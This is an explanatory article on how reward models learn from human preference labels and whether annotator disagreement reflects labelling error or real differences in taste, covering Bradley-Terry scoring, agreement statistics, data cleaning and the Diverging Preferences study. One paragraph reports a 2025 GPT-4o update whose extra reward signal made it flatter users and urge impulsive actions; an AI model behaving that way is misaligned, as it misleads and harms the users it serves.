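# Annotator Disagreement in Reward Model Evaluation: Labelling Error or Real Differences in Preference

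## How reward models learn from preference labels and how they are scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single score, which is higher for better responses. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is most useful where nobody can write a program to check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where no automatic test covers creativity, pace or plot, so a person has to read the story and judge it.

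People who read the same two responses often disagree about which is better. Some of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things, or many of them may have had no real preference until they had to choose. Developers who accept different explanations will collect different data, train on different targets and judge different reward models to be good.

### From several votes to one label

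Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and an annotator (a person paid or recruited to judge responses) has to choose one of the responses. Many annotators use a graded scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no tie option because it has an even number of steps. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, so training treats a slight preference the same as a strong one. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

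For HelpSteer3-Preference, an open NVIDIA dataset of some 40,000 response pairs, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators independently score each pair from −3 (first response much better) to +3 (second much better), with no zero, and justify the score in a sentence or two. If any annotator declared neither response valid, the team removed the pair. Otherwise, they kept the three scores closest together. If those were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair; if not, they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not use them to train reward models.

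If five annotators give +2, +1, +1, −1 and −3, the three closest scores (+2, +1 and +1) average 1.33, and the label becomes "second response slightly better". Two of the five annotators preferred the first response, one of them strongly, but the label doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues drop the most divided pairs because the task may be too subjective or because annotators may have missed something important. The filter doesn't distinguish between these two quite different explanations.

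Other datasets use a majority label, the response most annotators chose, which developers then treat as the correct answer. In MultiPref, two domain experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs, and the official labels follow the majority, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). With so few annotators, the majority label can easily differ from what most people would choose. If 60 per cent of a large population would choose A, a random sample of five people will favour B nearly one time in three. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset with even fewer annotators, in which most comparisons had only one.

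The vote share is the fraction of annotators who chose a given response, so it records how divided they were, which a majority label does not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side. A soft label is a training or test target that preserves the vote share, such as 0.6, instead of rounding it to a winner. The vote share only estimates the preference of the wider population. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives its variance as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the population's true share and m is the number of annotators. For a true share of 0.6, the typical error is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with a hundred.

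### From labels to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and fit it with a new final layer that produces a single number. Training then needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

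Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.6, the gap is 0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the probability is 1/1.67, or 0.60. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 101.6 also give 0.60. A single score therefore means very little without another to compare it with.

For each pair, training computes the probability that the formula assigns to the labelled winner and adjusts the model to raise it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. When the label is A, the penalty is 0.51 for a gap of 0.4 in A's favour, 0.05 for a gap of 3 in A's favour, and 0.91 for a gap of 0.4 in B's favour. The penalty keeps shrinking as the gap in A's favour widens, whether all five annotators chose A or only three did. With a soft label of 0.6 for A, the penalty is instead lowest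 where the predicted probability is 0.6, at a gap of about 0.405, and rises if the gap widens further.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number determines them, only the difference in scores affects the probability, and the annotator's identity doesn't matter. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

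The 0.60 can mean more than one thing. Lambert presents observed choices as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. *Judging with Confidence* instead defines the preference probability as the average of each annotator's own probability. If every annotator has a fixed opinion, that average is the fraction of annotators who prefer the response. A reward model can fit the same number under either interpretation.

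### Pairwise accuracy and why it matters

Developers test a reward model on preference pairs held out from its training. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response labelled as preferred. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on pairs, or 25 per cent on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which mostly compares one good response with three bad ones. *DualEval* (2026) reports a typical spread. On 376 pairs from general conversation, one reward model matched the human choice 74.2 per cent of the time and another 59.6 per cent; on 120 mathematics pairs, the figures were 87.5 and 70.8 per cent. The comparison covered only pairs with a clear human winner, so it excluded ties.

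Accuracy measures only whether the reward model scores the preferred response higher. A correct ranking counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 5, and a pair that split the annotators three to two counts the same as a unanimous one. Small differences in accuracy between models may also come from how the computation was run. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a rerun of one reward model on the same 985 prompts with a different batch size (the number of texts the computer processes at once), which should not affect the result. Accuracy moved from 76.4 to 77.6 per cent, and the article puts the unavoidable error on most results at 1 to 3 per cent.

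Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call ranking accuracy the primary metric for reward models. Their formal definition assumes a "ground truth" reward under which the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Nobody can observe this reward, so the human label stands in for it. The usual test therefore assumes, without testing, that there is one correct ranking.

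Developers care about the result because they use the reward model to train other models. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more, and no person needs to judge any of the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, used 75,815 prompts from an older collection of human preference pairs, but not its human labels, and took every reward from a publicly available reward model. How the makers of that reward model handled divided votes could therefore affect a system whose own developers had asked no annotators.

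A change in the reward signal can change a model's behaviour enough for users to notice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", which came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the primary signal. The episode is not evidence about annotator disagreement, because the added signal came from users' clicks rather than annotators' preference pairs.

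High accuracy does not guarantee good training, though. *R-Align* (2026) compares reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 with the performance of the models trained on their scores, and finds a correlation of only 0.366. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls the older benchmark RewardBench a useful proxy that does not always predict the outcome of training. Part of the explanation, according to Shang and colleagues, is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, while in training some wrong rankings do harm, others make no difference, and a few even speed up learning. Most people still compare reward models by accuracy, partly because it requires only a set of labelled pairs.

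### Agreement beyond chance

Those who build datasets usually report how far their annotators agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and agree on 70, and each chooses A in 50 of the 100. By chance, both would choose A in a quarter of the pairs and both would choose B in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

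Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one answer dominates. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator approved all 200 items and the other approved 199. They agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Preference labels are rarely this unbalanced, because developers can shuffle which response comes first. Chance agreement is then close to one half, and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. The three PhD students who labelled 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time, which on that assumption gives a kappa of about 0.6.

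A high kappa needs careful interpretation because it can depend on how the data were filtered or the annotators calibrated beforehand. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, using a weighted version that penalises opposite verdicts more than near misses. They computed it after removing outlying votes and pairs on which annotators were badly divided, and they credit the filtering for part of the result. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, reports 0.68 for five professional annotators who had gone through rounds of calibration until their agreement stabilised. Their agreement may show that they saw the same quality in the videos, or that they had learned to apply the same standard. A low kappa is just as ambiguous because it measures how much annotators disagree, not why.

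### Three readings of a 60:40 vote

Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B.

On the error view, A is the better response, each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of picking it, and the 40 votes for B are mistakes.

On the pluralist view, 60 people prefer A, 40 prefer B, and all 100 have reported their preference accurately. More careful labelling would not remove the disagreement, and training could do so only by teaching some of them to report a preference they do not have.

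The unsettled-preference view holds that the 100 people hardly care. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of having no preference and otherwise leans slightly towards A. Those with no preference pick at random because the form requires an answer, which gives each side about 40 votes. The rest add about 20 votes for A, so the count is again about 60 to 40.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes of this kind cannot distinguish between the three cases, or mixtures of them. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 60 per cent but no more information about its source. If two such cases produce the same vote share, any test that uses only the votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Lambert lists as an open question in RLHF whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal.

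What developers should do depends on why 40 annotators chose B. If those votes are mistakes, developers should collect more judgements, record A as the winner and train on it. If the votes are sincere, that procedure trains the model against the preferences of 40 of the 100 annotators, and Saravanan and colleagues name personalisation as the fitting response. If the annotators were mostly indifferent, developers should ask again with a tie as an option, or draw no conclusion from the pair. The reason for the split also affects how to judge a reward model that scores B above A. That score is an error if A is better, matches a real preference held by 40 annotators if the votes are sincere, and matters little if most annotators were indifferent. Pairwise accuracy against the majority label counts it as a failure in all three cases.

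## The view that disagreement is error around one correct ranking

The error view treats a preference label as a measurement, which is wrong when the annotator picks the worse response. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, define an unreliable label as one that names one response the winner although the other is "genuinely preferable". Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, formally assume that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison. They add that they use this assumption to combine conflicting votes, not to force one objectively correct answer on every prompt.

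### Why annotators make mistakes

Judging responses is hard work. For the average pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, an annotator has to read about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, based on the lengths that Wang and colleagues report. Someone in a hurry can easily miss a false date in the last paragraph, or forget that the user asked for three suggestions, not ten.

*Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) covers 42,611 tasks in which 751 annotators rated how well a search result matched a query, following explicit rules. For the query "Master of Puppets", for example, Metallica's song of that name is a perfect result and a Taylor Swift song is unacceptable. Unlike in most preference datasets, every rating was checked by experts, who had helped develop the guidelines. The researchers then trained a model to predict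 which ratings were wrong. Given one wrong rating and one right one, the model assigned the wrong one a higher risk of error 65 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the application. It relied heavily on the annotator's recent error rate and experience, and also used the time spent on the task. Differences in taste don't easily explain why experience or time should matter, although an annotator with unusual taste would also build up a record of overturned ratings.

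If many labels are mistakes, better information should improve them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then training a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and to 74.2 under the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain to 71.4 may not be real. The gain to 74.2 is hard to explain if the annotators' first impressions already reflected everything they wanted. However, several of the benchmarks test correctness, where a search engine helps most.

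### What pooling votes can do

Suppose each annotator picks the better response 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's slip makes nobody else's more likely. A majority of five is right when three, four or all five of them are:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five annotators each choose the correct response 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct about 84 per cent of the time. With eleven such annotators the figure is 92 per cent, and with twenty-five it is 98. Political theorists call this the Condorcet jury theorem, and it is the main reason for collecting several votes per pair.

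Giving reliable annotators more weight improves on a simple majority vote. Huang and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability without an answer key. They first guess the true preference for every pair and measure how often each annotator matches the guesses. They then revise the guesses to favour the annotators who matched more often, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses A, and five who are right 60 per cent of the time choose B. The first vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other five each multiply the odds on B by 1.5, or about 7.6 together. A is therefore slightly more likely to be the better response, even though the majority chose B.

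Huang and colleagues also give less weight in training to pairs that annotators disagree on, though their formula never reduces a pair's weight below half. They report better results than standard methods. But the procedure estimates reliability only from agreement among annotators, so an annotator with consistent but unusual preferences will get a low reliability score.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people want A, 30 per cent want B, and nobody has made a mistake. A majority of five annotators will choose A 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of twenty-five will do so 98 per cent of the time. These figures are the same as before, but the extra votes now only make it more certain that A is more popular. A developer who trains on the majority label will produce a reward model that ranks B second for everyone, including the 30 per cent who want B, and hiring more annotators will not change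 this.

### Removing disputed labels

Flaws in early datasets made the error view persuasive. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and the volunteer project Open Assistant (2023) had limited quality control, and Wang and colleagues count both as low-quality by later standards. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF before using it to test reward models, and had GPT-4 relabel entries four times to find the ambiguous ones. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists six sources of unreliability in the same dataset. Some are not mistakes, such as subjective questions like requests for travel recommendations, and annotators who see the same flaw but differ on how serious it is.

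Agreement was low even in the better datasets that followed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's predecessor to HelpSteer3.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) set out to raise agreement between annotators in *HelpSteer2*. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection. The team and its vendor then clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, which brought kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10 per cent of samples whose ratings still varied widely raised it to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. The team acknowledged that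 some of the differences could come from individual preferences rather than misunderstanding.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) covers a later release of direct comparisons on the same responses. It reports that agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after similar filtering, and to 0.878 after also excluding pairs that averaged close to a tie. Part of that rise comes from the filtering itself. Among any five votes between two options, at least three match, so keeping the three closest would produce perfect agreement even if each vote were decided by a coin toss. A scale with more options weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

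Reward models trained on the resulting data performed better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, against 79.1 for the same model trained on Open Assistant and 73.9 on HH-RLHF. But HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and stronger responses, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

Skywork-Reward-V2 offers a better test, because Liu and colleagues compared curated and uncurated versions of the same collection. They gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets. Annotators checked a small part under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. For most of the rest, the team used reward models and language models to decide which labels to trust, and kept 26 million pairs in all. In an early version of the project, adding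 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier model. On the benchmark that uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI responses, it scored 77.3, compared with 64.2. This is some of the best evidence for the error view, because the cleaned labels helped predict both which answers were correct and what other people would choose.

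Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs and put them back into training, which raised the average to 88.6. That should help only if most of those labels had been wrong. Yeh and Li got a different result when they compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table gives the average score a separate reward model assigned to responses from language models trained on each version of the data.

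| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

If a label is wrong, reversing it should recover information that removing it would lose. But reversal did worse than removal every time, and worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. Either many of the suspect labels were not mistakes, or the six reward models were often wrong about them. On HelpSteer2, which its makers had already filtered, eight of the 13 methods lowered the score. The test is also somewhat circular, since reward models picked out the suspect labels and another reward model judged the improvement. Yeh and Li also ran a second comparison, but the judge was GPT-4o rather than a person.

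### Clearer instructions

Preventing mistakes is better than filtering them out afterwards. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear and repeatable instructions, practice rounds with feedback, and tasks short enough not to tire people. They also advise running a small pilot and examining each disagreement to see whether the instructions caused it. HelpSteer2's annotators, for example, did not know whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Two people who answer that question differently will give different ratings even if they see the response the same way, and a rule about earlier turns would remove this disagreement without overriding anyone's taste.

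However, annotators can learn to apply rules consistently and still produce labels that few other people would agree with. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their annotators to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

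Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as noise to remove only where a task has one observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document. Where annotators must draw on their beliefs and experience, Kraus and Kroll expect disagreement to persist even with good instructions, and they want researchers to keep it. This fits their own study, in which participants judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement among 80 participants was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa for larger groups, even though they had seen a worked example and answered a practice question, and the researchers had excluded six others who failed an attention check. The questions were harder than average, because the researchers had picked ones on which two automatic classifiers disagreed.

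### When annotators share the same error

The figure of 84 per cent holds only if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose that a fifth of the pairs are misleading, for example because one response is fluent but contains a plausible falsehood, and that only 30 per cent of annotators choose correctly on those pairs, compared with 80 per cent on the rest. The average annotator is still right 70 per cent of the time, but a majority of five is right only 79 per cent of the time. Adding annotators never raises the majority's accuracy above 81 per cent. With a very large number of annotators it settles at 80 per cent, because the majority gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading pairs wrong.

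Filtering by agreement doesn't solve this, because it removes accidental slips but keeps the errors that annotators make together. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs on which all five annotators agree. If annotators make independent mistakes and are 70 per cent accurate on every pair, about 1.4 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong. When the trap pairs are included, about 11 per cent are wrong, and nearly all of those errors come from the traps. Peters and colleagues warn of a similar problem with automatic checks, where nobody notices an error if a model and the annotators misread the item in the same way.

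Annotators for NVIDIA's datasets may have shared habits that affected their ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models had produced more of the second responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly expressed firm preferences, while those from another, who handled the multilingual pairs, stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues think the first vendor may have trained its annotators to be decisive, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If training caused the difference, some of the agreement within each group is due to the vendor rather than the responses.

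### Benchmarks with answers that can be checked

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by using questions whose answers don't depend on a vote. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to avoid "prescribing subjective preferences". One of its mathematics items gives the angles of a triangle as 27, 73 and 80 degrees and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response calls it acute, and the three wrong ones call it obtuse. An annotator who prefers one of the wrong responses for its style has made a mistake.

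The other parts of the benchmark work similarly. Short programs check whether a response followed an instruction, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. For factual accuracy, the team kept only items where two language models agreed on which response was right, which removed about 30 per cent. For general requests, including writing tasks, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the user's, so a reward model can pass without ranking two good pieces of writing. In the safety section, Malik and colleagues left out subjective matters and other categories where people disagree about what a model should do.

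The benchmark also includes 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. This part of the benchmark does not assume that one response is best, but it covers only questions where everybody would accept all the correct answers.

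The design produced a useful test of reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 of them each pick the best of 16 responses to a range of tasks, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. Most of those tasks, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, also had checkable answers.

It is less clear how well RewardBench 2 tracks human preference. Across 17 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on the Chatbot Arena votes. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad models that the team had trained on reversed labels. Two of these scored below all the others on every benchmark, which pushes the correlation up. Without the three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.46 with the human votes and 0.81 with a benchmark of correct answers. The 0.46 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 14 models, whose scores on the human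 votes spanned only four points. Still, among reward models that a developer might use, RewardBench 2 appears to be a much better guide to correctness than to what people choose.

Filtering can cause the same gap in a benchmark that does use human votes. Suppose its makers start with 1,000 pairs and drop the 300 that divided their annotators. A reward model that matches the majority on 90 per cent of the remaining pairs and half of the dropped ones will score 90 per cent, but it would have scored 78 per cent on the full set. The published score is accurate for pairs on which people largely agree, but it overstates how well the model predicts human preference in general.

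## The view that disagreement reflects real differences in values and taste

Two annotators can read the same pair of responses with equal care and prefer different ones, and on the pluralist view neither has made a mistake. For example, if a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one annotator may prefer a thorough discussion of the recipient's style, and another may prefer a two-sentence answer.

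### Human label variation

Researchers who label text for machine learning debated this question before preference comparisons of AI responses existed. In 2005 Poesio and Artstein took ambiguity into account when they measured how reliably annotators identify what a pronoun refers to. In 2011 Alm suggested that some subjective tasks have no real ground truth, so it may be more useful to ask whether a label is acceptable than whether it is right. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a task many people had considered objective, and found plausible variation in the labels for at least 20 per cent of their data.

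Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, brought this scattered work together under the term "human label variation", which means variation among labels that are all plausible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. In one example, somebody asks whether everything is OK, and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator who must label the reply yes or no can defend either choice.

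Plank accepts that annotators also make mistakes, such as slips of attention, and says that distinguishing these from variation is an open problem. The paper divides existing methods into those that resolve variation, such as majority votes and filtering, and those that embrace it. Most researchers who proposed methods of the second kind still tested them against a single correct label per item.

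Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how researchers first discarded variation in labels as noise, and later used it as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues want researchers to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. On this view, a developer has a reason to preserve variation even when a majority label would give a more accurate reward model, whereas a signal is worth keeping only while it improves some result.

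Supporters of this view point to changes in how people use language software. Early programs did jobs such as tagging parts of speech, where an expert could supply the answer. People now ask language models for help with creative writing or counselling, and annotators who judge the results may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish every annotator's labels and choose annotators who represent the population the model will serve.

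### What a majority label records

When people compare two responses, each is often better in a different way. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of responses separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2 per cent of the pairs, the annotator preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. To pick an overall winner in such a pair, an annotator must decide how much each criterion matters.

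Suppose two annotators agree that response A deserves 8 out of 10 for thoroughness and 4 for brevity, while B deserves 5 and 8. The first weighs the two qualities equally, which gives A an average of 6 and B 6.5, and chooses B. The second gives thoroughness 70 per cent of the weight, which gives A 6.8 and B 5.9, and chooses A. They agree about every quality of both responses, so neither can correct the other by pointing out something the other missed.

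If 60 of 100 annotators weigh the criteria equally, the majority label is B. That label reflects which priorities were more common among these annotators, and a developer who recruited elsewhere might get A. Majority voting also overrules the same people repeatedly. Someone who always wants more detail is outvoted every time most annotators want less, whereas occasional slips get an annotator outvoted only on scattered pairs.

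On the error view, replacing one group of careful annotators with another should not change the labels much. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time.

Chance could produce that apparent difference in priorities between experts and everyone else. If all four annotators independently picked the better response about 82 per cent of the time, two agreeing crowdworkers would contradict two agreeing experts about as often as observed. Jha also got the same ranking of the six AI models in the dataset from either group's labels. The result shows that many individual labels depend on whom the developer hires, but it doesn't show why.

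### How often annotators diverge, and over what

The most detailed evidence for the pluralist view is *Diverging Preferences*, which Michael Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025. Three of them had also built HelpSteer2. For this study, the team restored the samples on which annotators disagreed, which were missing from HelpSteer2's published version, bringing it to about 12,000 pairs. They released the individual votes and analysed the pairs together with MultiPref. Most of the prompts came from real users.

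Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a difference of one point between an annotator's two ratings counts as slight, and two or more as significant. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

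The totals alone are weak evidence of differences in values or taste. Four annotators who each chose the better response 88 per cent of the time, and erred independently, would split on 40 per cent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at what the responses in contested pairs had in common. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each by cause.

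| Cause | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | How to interpret the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of a creative piece | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
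| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160 for each dataset, because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The necklace question is a verbosity case, with one response of 356 words and the other of 53. In an example of "underspecified task", a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. An example of "aesthetic taste" is a pair of recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

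These examples are convincing because sensible people could easily take either side of each, and it is hard to imagine a guideline that would prove one side wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

Their table supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers assigned the causes afterwards, without asking the annotators to explain their votes or showing them the same pair again. Their classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two people had to pick exactly the same set of causes. The samples were also small. Even with 100 pairs, a figure of 24 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

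The causes describe differences between the responses, so the last row, "Errors", covers pairs in which a response contains a mistake that some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. It doesn't count annotators' own mistakes, although Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. A disagreement would appear under verbosity if an annotator skimmed the 356-word response and missed its best point, and under errors if two people saw the same factual slip and reasonably differed on how much it matters.

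The analysis also lacks a comparison with pairs on which annotators agreed. Responses from different models often differ in length, so raters might have found a length difference in 40 per cent of uncontested pairs as well. Without the rate for those pairs, nobody can tell how much verbosity increases the likelihood of disagreement.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same votes and found that helpfulness ratings included both low and high scores for 24.3 per cent of HelpSteer2 responses. The figure for correctness was almost the same, 24.2 per cent. This fits the pluralist view less well, because taste doesn't easily explain why people disagree about whether a response is correct.

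Wang, He and colleagues conclude that people disagree more about subjective qualities, because annotators in MultiPref gave fully consistent answers on harmlessness for 87.1 per cent of pairs. But the annotators may have agreed so often because many of those pairs contained two harmless responses. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called 94.6 per cent of safety comparisons a tie.

### Can a reward model detect a contested pair?

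A developer might want a reward model to give two responses similar scores when people disagree about them, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset and scoring 500 new pairs. One version learned to predict the average HelpSteer2 rating of each response. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority, and by 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides.

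Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed ones, but this model's gap of 1.22 is about midway between its gaps for agreed preferences and ties. Even so, the gap widened where annotators disagreed more sharply, and it should narrow there if the model reflects disagreement.

They then measured detection directly, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen sharply contested pair as more doubtful than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model that gives each response a single score, a small gap between the two scores indicates doubt.

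| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Share of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

None of the single-score models beat guessing. Two large public reward models did no better on MultiPref, where Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.49 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.40. Training on every vote, including the dissent that a majority label hides, didn't help either. One difficulty is that a small gap between two responses' scores can mean either that people are divided or that they all find the responses equally good, and a single score per response can't distinguish the two.

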